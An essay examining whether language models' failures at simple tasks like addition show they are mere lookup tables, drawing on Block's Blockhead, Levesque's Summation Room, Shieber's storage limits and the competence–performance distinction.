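# Does Failing at a Task Show That an AI Model Is Only a Lookup Table?

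## The argument from a failed task to a lookup table

People disagree about whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work out their answers or only retrieve what they have stored, and both sides can cite evidence from mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Seven months earlier, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the leading models of the time got worse at adding two whole numbers as the numbers grew longer. People rarely show this combination, since anyone who proves theorems learned to add as a child. Many observers find the failed sums more revealing. They reason that a program that cannot add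 cannot be computing anything, so it must have retrieved its more impressive answers from storage.

### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developers train to predict the next piece of text, called a token. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with no meaning of its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *How come Chat cannot do simple math?* points out that ChatGPT has tokens for the numbers from 000 to 999, so a long number also reaches the model in blocks of digits.

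The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the rest of the text. For example, the list for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token, which the program adds to the text before running the network again.

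After this first training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can help with sums. A model that answers at once has to compute the leading digits of a total in a single forward pass, while a model that first writes out the columns can use its earlier results, because they are now part of the text.

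### The argument and its premises

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The model fails at task X.
2. A system that computed its answers would not fail at X.
3. Whatever does not compute its answers retrieves stored ones.
4. What holds for X holds for the model as a whole.

Therefore the model is only a lookup table.

In this argument, a lookup table is a store that pairs each whole input with its answer and does nothing else. Computing an answer means working it out from the parts of the input. With these definitions, the argument is valid, so rejecting the conclusion requires rejecting a premise. Premise 1 is a matter of observation, while premises 2, 3 and 4 are disputed.

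Few people state all four premises. A writer for Mind Matters (2025), a site for news and opinion about AI, asked several models about a version of tic-tac-toe in which the players rotate the empty grid by 90 degrees before playing. The rotation doesn't change the game, but none of the models noticed this. The writer argued that truly reasoning models "would have immediately recognized the irrelevance of the rotation", which is premise 2 almost word for word. The writer added that it would be truly surprising if models could solve puzzles that nobody had solved on the internet and no trainer had anticipated, which covers premises 3 and 4.

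In *Chatbots will never count to 100, not really*, the blogger Scott Andrew (2026) describes a user who told ChatGPT to count to one hundred without skipping a number. It got to ten and continued with "and so on all the way up to one hundred". Andrew guesses that the training text is full of people counting to ten, and that the chatbot is "just reciting whatever words it predicts a human would say". In a footnote, Andrew grants that other people have got ChatGPT to count to one hundred correctly, and replies that this was not counting either. But if a correct count and a botched one both show that the model is reciting, then the botched one was not the evidence, and the conclusion must rest on some prior view of what such a model can be.

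**Premise 1** is a modest claim, but "fails" needs a model, a date and a set of conditions. In May 2025 *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check of multiplication problems up to nine digits by nine, found no model that could solve the hardest one. In its June 2026 update, three newer models got every problem right. A model may also fail only some of the time. In *Math is hard* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed a model built for arithmetic that got 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications right. He complained that any pocket calculator would get them all right. That is true, but getting about one problem in seven wrong is not failure in the same sense as getting every problem wrong.

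**Premise 2** is a universal claim, so one system that computes and still fails is enough to refute it. An eight-digit pocket calculator adds by a fixed procedure, yet it fails at every sum whose total has nine digits. Anyone defending the premise has to claim that nothing similar explains the model's failure, such as limited working space, a misread input or an occasional slip. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025), a philosophy blog post, raises the possibility that arithmetic is hard for language models for reasons unrelated to whether they follow rules. A defender could weaken the premise to "a system that computed its answers would *rarely* fail at something so easy". This is much more believable, but it makes the argument probabilistic rather than deductive. The failure then supports the lookup table explanation only to the extent that a table would be more likely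 than a computing system to fail at X.

A single failure can leave several explanations open. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by theoretical computer scientists, offers three guesses about why ChatGPT got an easy problem wrong. The free ChatGPT may have been a different system from the one that had solved Olympiad problems. ChatGPT may do well only when an answer is on the web or "can even be reconstructed from what's on the web". The third guess is that "it's only human". The second guess is the closest to the lookup table, but it allows for reconstruction, which a table cannot do.

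**Premise 3** is true only if there are just two kinds of system, with nothing in between. Yet people who make the argument often describe something in between. Marcus wrote that the arithmetic model was "generalizing by similarity", doing better on problems in or near its training set. A lookup table can't answer a problem that is only near one it has stored. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes errors in multiplication to "superficial pattern-matching rather than arithmetic algorithms", but it also cites work in which models got the first digit of an answer right and the last digit wrong. If the models had retrieved the whole answer from a table, they should have got both digits right.

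"Pattern matching" is a broad term. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in sentences with random nonsense and found that models could often recover the meaning. A model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair", a pairing nobody could have stored in advance. This process is not the retrieval of a whole stored answer, though whether to call it computing is a further question.

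**Premise 4** is the most important premise and the least defended. It generalises twice, first from the failed problems to the whole ability (from long sums to addition), then from that ability to everything the model does. Keller and Eisenmann trace such inferences to a belief that cognitive abilities are all or nothing. They concede that if this were true, any significant gap between people and models on a task would prove that the models lack the ability. But they reply that abilities come in degrees and are unevenly spread even among people, and that evidence of models generalising beyond their training data leaves no excuse for counting the failures and dismissing the successes. One of their examples is a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, who inferred from failures on scaled-up logic puzzles that "reasoning" models do not think. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong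 Reasons?* (2026) recounts that models of this type were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon afterwards. The medals do not show how the models reached their answers, but they make it hard to generalise from the puzzle failures to everything else the models do.

### Milder claims

Some of the argument's appeal comes from its neighbours, which are easier to defend.

Failures directly show that models are *unreliable*. Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* reports a series of wrong answers from early 2025 to questions about the letters in a phrase, and concludes that one should be careful about trusting any current system's answer where counting is involved. This was sensible advice whatever goes on inside the system, since even a machine that does calculate, such as a calculator with a sticky key, can be unreliable.

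The claim that models do not understand what they produce is deeper, but it does not show that they are lookup tables either. In *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, Stephen Diehl says that models comprehend nothing and compares them to calculators, which are good at arithmetic but have no grasp of number theory. Calculators still compute their answers, so if the comparison is a good one, a model could do the same without understanding anything.

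The claim that a model has memorised a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is a claim about stored answers. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case in which GPT-4 did well on published tests of the ability to track other people's beliefs, and critics objected that the questions had probably been in its training data. The critics were questioning a success, and only on those tests. Even if they were right, the model could still have computed its answers to other questions.

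### What "only" adds

This debate predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote about GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and a machine learning researcher responded that it was still a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher which blends up the internet". Alexander replied that the description also fits people, who do the same kind of thing as GPT-2 but do it better (SSC Podcast, 2019). He supported this by comparing plagiarists. A careless one copies a sentence, a more careful one changes some words, the next changes the whole structure, and the most careful keeps only the idea, at which point nobody calls it plagiarism.

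This is a fair answer to someone who uses "pattern matcher" as an insult, but it makes the label too broad to help anyone decide which systems compute. In the same essay, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, Alexander imagined a vastly larger successor that proves P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, and said it would still be a brute-force pattern matcher. The label therefore covers GPT-2, the researcher's mother and this imagined successor.

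In *Against LLM Reductionism* (2023), Erich Grunewald objected to the word "just" in the claim that language models are just look-up tables. Grunewald, who disclaimed any expertise in machine learning, granted that the models are "in a sense, massive look-up tables", since they map inputs to outputs and often seem to rely on memorisation. But Grunewald thought "just" implied further claims, namely that models rely purely on rote memorisation and never infer a rule, that nothing sophisticated happens inside them, and that they cannot produce anything unique. Grunewald judged some of these claims false of at least some models and the rest unproven. Part of the evidence came from a Google model that solved about half the problems in a set of competition mathematics. Its developers searched the training data for traces of the hundred problems it did best on and found none, and the model did no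 worse when they changed the wording or the numbers in problems. Grunewald acknowledged that nobody had examined the model's internals to find the rules it used.

The concession was probably too generous. Every calculator maps inputs to outputs, so if that were enough to make something a lookup table, the term would no longer contrast with computing. The roboticist Ricardo Tellez (2026) stretches the term in a similar way in *LLMs or ELIZA on steroids*. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot, matched keywords against a hand-written table of replies. Tellez argues that a language model's hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers are a larger version of the same thing: "it is still a table". His argument rests on how developers build the models, not on any failed task, so pointing to a correct sum would not answer it. But a table whose cells combine to produce replies that nobody entered is not the kind of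 table meant in the conclusion above.

In the strict sense, a model is only a lookup table if it does nothing but retrieve stored answers, whatever the input. A single recited fact can show that a model retrieves some stored answers, but the model may also compute others. A child doing long multiplication recalls that seven eights are fifty-six, then carries, shifts and adds. So no amount of evidence of memorisation shows that a model is only a lookup table, unless there is also evidence that it never computes.

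People also use "only" to mean that a description is complete at its own level, as in "it is only predicting the next token". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts this description of the mechanism as accurate, but finds it misleading when treated as the whole story or as grounds for dismissal. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why, if the lowest-level description is always preferred, anyone should stop at tokens instead of calling the models "just number crunchers". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of denying that a system can model some mental capacity merely because its workings can be described less abstractly. The same reasoning would imply that a calculator does not add because it only switches transistors.

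*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using such a low-level account against a higher-level one. Its examples are beliefs and pain, but the distinction also applies to arithmetic. Someone may argue that retrieval already explains all the model's answers, so there is no need to say that it computes. Retrieval would then have to explain the correct answers as well as the wrong ones, and a failed sum doesn't show that it does. Someone may instead argue that predicting tokens rules out computing. That claim needs a reason, since one way to predict what follows "47 + 35 =" is to add the numbers, and a failed sum doesn't provide one.

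### The altered task

A better argument compares a model's performance on two versions of a task. The model does well on the familiar version, then does badly when researchers change a detail that should not affect the method. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind to simple problems in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. The model's success on the familiar version rules out many innocent explanations for the failure, because it shows that the model can evidently take in a question of this kind and produce an answer of the right form. Instead of premise 2, this argument needs only the claim that a system which worked out the familiar answers would also work out the altered ones, and this is quite plausible when the alterations really are minor.

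A drop in accuracy on altered questions suggests a lookup table only if the altered questions are as clear and as hard as the originals. Testing people on both versions could help to establish this. The drop also has to appear across many alterations, not just one. Given a question it has not stored, a pure lookup table returns either nothing or the answer to some other question, so its accuracy on altered questions should fall almost to zero. If a model's accuracy fell from, say, 95 per cent to 80, familiarity with the original questions would have helped it, but a pure lookup table could not have scored 80 per cent on the altered ones.

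## Lookup tables, rules of thumb and procedures

A model that gets 80 per cent of altered questions right is doing more than looking up whole answers, but it may still lack a method that works every time. Under Premise 3, a model either computes its answers or retrieves stored ones, which leaves out this possibility. The premise is true only if there is nothing between a pure table and a full procedure.

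### One entry for every question

A lookup table pairs each whole input with its answer, so it can answer only inputs that exactly match an entry. The entries for 47 + 35 and 47 + 36 are unrelated. Each question needs its own entry, so covering twice as many questions takes twice as many entries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so cannot give the answer to 13 × 12.

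*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures this wastefulness. It takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give and divides it by the storage the system uses. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (mb). A thousand entries of ten bits score about 0.001, and a million entries of twenty bits score about 0.000001, so the score approaches zero as the table grows. The ratio is a reasonable index of how much a system gets out of what it stores, though calling it a measure of intelligence is a much bigger claim than is needed here.

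### A table that never fails

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described the most famous lookup table in philosophy. He was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His machine works like this:

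1. Consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is finite too, though enormous.
2. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. They record all these strings on tape.
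4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. In a footnote he added that the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is elementary, not because its replies are borrowed. An identical machine that formed by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent. So whether behaviour is intelligent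 depends partly on how the system produces it.

Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* brings it into the debate about today's systems. But it is a poor example for anyone who argues from a failed task, because a complete table never fails unless the hardware breaks down. Block pointed out that his machine would do better than any real person, since people misread sentences, get bored and get distracted.

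Someone who sees a model get a sum wrong and calls it a lookup table must therefore have in mind a table that is incomplete or has wrong entries. Such tables are easy to make. But a table could exactly reproduce any pattern of right and wrong answers to a finite set of questions, including a person's, so we can't distinguish a lookup table from any other system by failure alone. The number of entries the table would need is more informative.

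### The Summation Room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque worked this number out for addition in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagined a Summation Room occupied by a person who cannot add. The person receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the total, with only a book for help.

Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible ten-digit number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, each section has ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The occupant turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and continues to the twentieth level, where the total is printed, and copies it out. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer, and memorising the book would not change that.

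Book A would be too large to build. It would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰), so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. A shorter book wouldn't help, because he estimated that engineers at the time could store at most about 10²⁰ numbers. A book of that size would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a random sheet.

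Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a table with ten rows and ten columns, and four short procedures:

- PROC1 takes two digits and finds the two-digit number where their row and column meet. For 7 and 5 the number is 12.
- PROC2 adds one digit to a three-digit running total. It uses PROC1 on the digit and the last digit of the total, then on the carry and the middle digit, then on any further carry and the first digit.
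- PROC3 takes a whole column of digits and applies PROC2 to each of them in turn.
- PROC4 applies PROC3 to the columns from right to left. After each column the occupant writes down the last digit of the running total and starts the next column with the other two. After the leftmost column the occupant writes down the entire running total.

Here is how a shortened version of the book handles 47 + 85 + 96:

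| Column | Digit | Total before | Three lookups | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 | 000 | 7, 0 → 07; 0, 0 → 00; 0, 0 → 00 | 007 |
| Units | 5 | 007 | 5, 7 → 12; 1, 0 → 01; 0, 0 → 00 | 012 |
| Units | 6 | 012 | 6, 2 → 08; 0, 1 → 01; 0, 0 → 00 | 018 |
| Tens | 4 | 001 | 4, 1 → 05; 0, 0 → 00; 0, 0 → 00 | 005 |
| Tens | 8 | 005 | 8, 5 → 13; 1, 0 → 01; 0, 0 → 00 | 013 |
| Tens | 9 | 013 | 9, 3 → 12; 1, 1 → 02; 0, 0 → 00 | 022 |

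The units column ends at 018, so the occupant writes 8 and starts the tens column at 001. The tens column ends at 022. Writing 022 in front of the 8 gives 0228, and 228 is the correct sum. A full sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers takes 600 lookups, all in the same 100-entry table.

The occupant need not realise that any of this is arithmetic. The digits could be ten unfamiliar squiggles. Levesque still says that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, because he takes adding to be finding the sums of arbitrary numbers by splitting them up, recalling the answers to small additions, and combining the results. Schoolchildren do much the same when they add in columns.

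The size of the memorised part does not affect whether a method counts as adding. Book D works like Book B but takes the columns two at a time, using a 100 × 100 table, so it adds in base 100. Book C uses a device that stores all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers. Its user adds the twenty numbers to a running total one by one, which is addition in base 10¹⁰. In binary, a 2 × 2 table would be enough. (A language model that reads numbers in blocks of three digits could similarly work in base 1000.) Levesque counts all of these methods as adding.

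But suppose the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the occupant did it with a single query to Book C's device. Levesque would not call that adding. The device has the same 10²⁰ entries as before, but it is now the entire method instead of one component of a procedure for adding twenty numbers.

For Levesque, the answer depends on whether the method extends to other cases. Strictly speaking, Book B teaches its reader to add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and Levesque admits that calling this "addition" is generous. People call it that anyway because they can see that a version for lists of any length would need perhaps one more page. Book A can't be extended this way because it needs a new entry for every new list and has a fixed number of pages.

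The user of Book B computes the total for each sheet by retrieving 600 stored answers. This casts doubt on premise 3, which treats retrieving and computing as mutually exclusive. A table found inside a network could likewise be just one part of a procedure.

Levesque also claims that once there are too many answers to look up, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, manipulate the pieces and put the answer together. This is convincing for a room that gets every sheet right, but a room that gets four sheets in five right might be relying on shortcuts that happen to work for most lists. His argument assumes that every answer is correct, so it is harder to accept for language models, which are in dispute because they sometimes give wrong answers.

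### How long a table could keep talking

It is harder to count the entries for a conversation, since nobody can list the sensible replies. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, got round this by counting bits of information. He took a speaking rate of 200 words a minute and about five bits per word, which comes to 16.7 bits per second. Each further bit doubles the number of conversations that the machine has to cover. A conversation of t seconds therefore needs room for about 2 to the power 16.7t possibilities, and the longest conversation that a machine can cover is:

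t = log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7

Shieber first considered a machine whose memory is the size of the universe and holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. It would run out after 36.6 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and so a thousand times larger in volume, the machine would last 0.6 seconds longer. Signals also need time to cross the memory, and a machine small enough for them to arrive before the conversation ends would last only about 27 seconds. Work in quantum gravity suggests that the capacity of a region depends on its surface area, not its volume, which lowers the limit to about 18 seconds. A more realistic machine, a mile in radius with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber wrote that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing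 Test at all".

Another computer scientist, Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted typed messages instead. He limited the judge to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of common words, and still arrived at about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn. For fifty turns he gave a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. (Fifty times 367 is actually 18,350, but a slip of 850 zeros makes no difference to the argument.)

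Block anticipated this objection. He roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim.

Block also doubted that physics rules the machine out. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. A less ambitious machine could use only the 850 words of Basic English, imitate people's lapses of attention and rely on conversational tricks, though he conceded that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size. He answered the complaint that his machine fails once a test outlasts its recordings by pointing out that no human could live long enough to pass a five-hundred-year test either.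 Many years later, writing in an online discussion as NedBlock (2010), he said more bluntly that "of course the machine is impossible" and that the point was conceptual.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In an earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber accepted that such a machine is conceivable, so passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argued only that, on very weak assumptions about physics, anything that actually passes must be doing more than memorising. One could add this to the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to reply sensibly without the required resources growing exponentially. Block considered this amendment and replied that anyone who adopts it has conceded his main point, because it sets a condition on the machine's internal processing.

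The argument from a failed task depends on what is physically possible, because calling a language model a lookup table is a claim about how a physical object works. The fact that Blockhead is conceivable does not support that claim. But the physical limits on table size matter only when there are very many possible inputs. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has just 10,000 entries and would fit on any phone, so a correct answer to 47 + 35 does not rule out a table.

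### Between table and procedure

In the parable *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, imagined people trying to build an adding machine by storing one fact after another. They add by instinct and don't know how they do it. Experts have typed addition facts for numbers from zero to one hundred into their calculators, so entering "two hundred plus two hundred" returns "Error: Outrange". Many philosophers say that the calculators only simulate addition. Other people propose storing more facts, having the machine gather them from the web, or waiting for computers as powerful as the brain.

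The calculators cannot go further because they treat "thirty-seven" as a label with no internal structure, and none of these proposals addresses that. *Artificial Addition* explains that a real computer chip can add two large numbers because it holds them as ordered structures of 32 bits. Each extra digit multiplies the number of facts about pairs of numbers by a hundred, but adds only one more column of work for someone using Book B's method.

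The parable has proved less accurate as a warning to engineers. It ridicules the idea of training neural networks to do arithmetic without their creators ever understanding how they do it. Developers have since trained networks that do a good deal of arithmetic by methods nobody designed, and the developers did not have to find the missing insight first. The parable is still right about structure, because no network could cover long numbers if it treated each one as an opaque label.

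Several kinds of system lie between those calculators and a chip. The one closest to a table returns the nearest stored example when there is no exact match. If it had stored 46 + 35 = 81 but not 47 + 35, it would answer 81 when asked for 47 + 35, which is wrong but close. It still retrieves a whole answer, but unlike a pure table, it needs some measure of how similar two questions are. Marcus may have had this in mind when he wrote of "generalizing by similarity".

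A system can also interpolate, which means blending the stored answers on either side of a question. Suppose it has stored 40 + 35 = 75 and 50 + 35 = 85, and is asked for 47 + 35. Since 47 is seven-tenths of the way from 40 to 50, it goes seven-tenths of the way from 75 to 85 and gets 82, which is correct. Interpolation works for addition because the totals rise in even steps, but squares rise in uneven ones. Given 40² = 1600 and 50² = 2500, the same method produces 2230 for 47², when the correct answer is 2209. The system did not retrieve 2230, since that number was not stored, but it has no real method for squaring numbers either.

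A rule with a blank in it is another step away from a table. McDermott imagines a judge who gives the name Pradeep and later asks the program to recall it. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. If the program copies the name into a storage slot and reads it back, it needs only one branch for all of them. ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot, used rules like this. As Block describes it, the program ranked its keywords, so that "father" took priority over "everybody", and it swapped "you" and "I". If someone typed "You don't agree with me", it could reply "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" Nobody had stored that reply as a whole, so by the strict definition ELIZA was more than a lookup table, although Block fairly called it "totally without intelligence".

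Arithmetic has its own rules of thumb. For example, two odd numbers have an even sum, and the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers. Each rule settles only part of the answer, but a few together can settle all of it. For 58 + 26, one rule uses the 8 and the 6 to find that the answer ends in 4. Another roughly estimates that the answer is between 80 and 89, and only 84 fits both. A system with these two rules could get many sums right that it had never seen, without carrying digits. If its estimate were too high, say between 90 and 99, it would answer 94 and be wrong by exactly ten.

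These two rules are not a procedure like Book B, because they don't show how to add ten-digit numbers. But they work on parts of the question and combine the results, and it would be odd to describe that as retrieving a stored answer. Premise 3 is therefore false. A system may lack a general procedure for addition without being a lookup table, and one would expect some systems of this kind to make mistakes such as 94.

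Where language models fall on this scale is an empirical question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* surveys evidence from their behaviour and internal workings and concludes, with some qualifications, that they are more than "approximate lookup tables" that memorise common patterns and repeat them.

### Computing without understanding

The philosopher John Searle's best-known argument, like the comparison with calculators, separates computing from understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts how Searle, in 1980, imagined himself in a room with a book of English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to pass back good answers, though he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer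 running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Some critics reply that the man and the book together understand Chinese, even if the man alone does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque devised the Summation Room to challenge this answer, arguing that anyone who memorised a book good enough for the job would learn Chinese by doing so. Whoever is right, Searle assumes that the man carries out the program, so his argument doesn't support the claim that a model merely looks up its answers.

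### A working definition

McDermott questions whether computing can be clearly separated from looking things up. Programmers often "unroll" a loop by replacing an instruction to repeat a step with several copies of the step. He argues that a long series of such changes, none of which alters the program's behaviour, could make a program with a fixed time limit equivalent to Block's table. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott can find no plausible point at which it stopped being so. He concludes that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too.

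Something similar could happen to Book B. With unlimited time and paper, someone could follow its instructions for every possible sheet and write down the totals, producing Book A. No single total would turn the procedure into a table, but a gradual change can still be large, as when grains of sand become a heap. The pamphlet would have grown to 10²⁰⁰ entries and would no longer be easy to extend to longer lists. All the adding would also have happened before anyone passed a sheet into the room.

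A definition of genuine computation should therefore allow for degrees. The following one will serve for the rest of the discussion:

*A system genuinely computes its answers to a class of questions to the extent that, when a question arrives, it works on parts of the question and combines the results, using operations that it applies to many different questions, so that it can correctly answer far more questions than it has stored answers for.*

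Whether a system computes its answers or looks them up can depend on the class of questions. A model might compute short sums but retrieve the capital of France, and Book C's device is part of a computation for lists of twenty numbers but only a table for pairs. A system can compute without using the method taught in schools. Levesque mentions a procedure from 1962 that multiplies two n-digit numbers in roughly n^1.58 steps, where the school method takes n², and it is still multiplication. A system can also compute and make errors. Someone who used Book B and occasionally misread a row of the table would still be computing the totals, including some of the wrong ones.

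The two rules that produced 84 meet the definition for short sums, but to a lesser degree than Book B because they cover far fewer cases. A system that returns the nearest stored example does not meet it, because it never builds an answer from parts. Interpolation is harder to classify. A system that blends neighbouring answers does some computation when it receives a question, and for sums it can be exactly right about cases it has never stored, but for squares it is right only about cases it has stored.

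## When a failure shows that an ability is missing

Someone who uses Book B and misreads a row of the table computes a wrong total. This is a counterexample to premise 2, which states that a system that computed its answers would not fail. But it is a weak objection, because most people who see a chatbot get a sum wrong already accept that computing systems can err. They think that failing at something this easy is too bad to be a slip. To judge whether they are right, we need a way to tell a missing ability from other causes of failure.

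### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. He held that people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences because they follow unconscious rules. A speaker who loses track halfway through a long sentence still knows those rules.

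Competence is often defined as the knowledge behind a capacity, and performance as the behaviour that shows it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, attribute these definitions to a 2020 paper by the psychologist Chaz Firestone. They worry that "knowledge" may properly apply only to people, so their own definitions avoid the word. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

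Good performance and competence can occur without each other. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or know the material but do badly because of panic. A phone that stored every sum of two numbers below 100 would get full marks on a test of such sums, yet it could not add 100 and 1.

It makes sense to read "under ideal conditions" as holding the system fixed and varying only its circumstances, such as the wording of the question or the time the system has to work on it. If ideal conditions included further training, almost any network would be competent at almost anything.

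Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model really has an ability when it does well, but seldom ask whether something got in its way when it does badly. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière notes that some critics go further and use the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistic theory, on the grounds that the models capture only patterns of usage. He thinks this dismissal may be premature.

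### Three things that can get in the way

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a test of some ability always shows that it lacks the ability. An auxiliary factor is something outside the ability that makes the system fail. Such factors also affect tests of animals and children. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a visible mark on an animal and watches whether it uses its reflection to remove it. An animal that recognises itself will still fail if it doesn't care about the mark. A bilingual child may fail a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude, and a student who can't solve a problem in their head may solve it at once with pen and paper.

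Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor for language models. One is an added task demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. Their example comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who tested whether models are sensitive to subject-verb agreement. In one version, Hu and Frank showed a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to reply with the number of the better one. In the other, they asked the model nothing and counted it as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The second method often gave better results. A model that passes only the second test tracks agreement but can't reliably report a judgement about it.

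A model can also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the experimenter chooses before it produces a word. In one test, it had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds, with no change to its training. Ordinary models face a similar limit when they have to answer without written reasoning.

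The last kind is interference between mechanisms. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network memorised its training examples and also developed a general method. Until a later phase of training removed the memorised answers, they interfered with the method, so the network got new sums wrong even though it contained a working procedure. Someone who saw only those errors might have wrongly concluded that the network was just a lookup table.

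### Nested sentences

Two published disputes are about auxiliary factors. One concerns sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". Each verb has to match its own subject, so "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys".

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. When the inner subject stood next to its verb, as in "the man holds", the models made almost no errors on that verb. Adding three words between the two, such as "near the cabinet", pushed every model below chance on the inner verb in one condition. The researchers concluded that the models fall short in processing that depends on the nested structure of a sentence.

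A model that guessed the verb form would be right about half the time, so something must have been steering these models towards the wrong form when they scored below chance. This happened when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". A rule of thumb such as "go with the majority of the nouns" would produce this error. The models also generally favoured plural verbs, which would have made the error more likely.

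The comparison with people came from an earlier paper, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), which tested Italian speakers and an older type of network trained on Italian. The speakers also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they still performed above chance.

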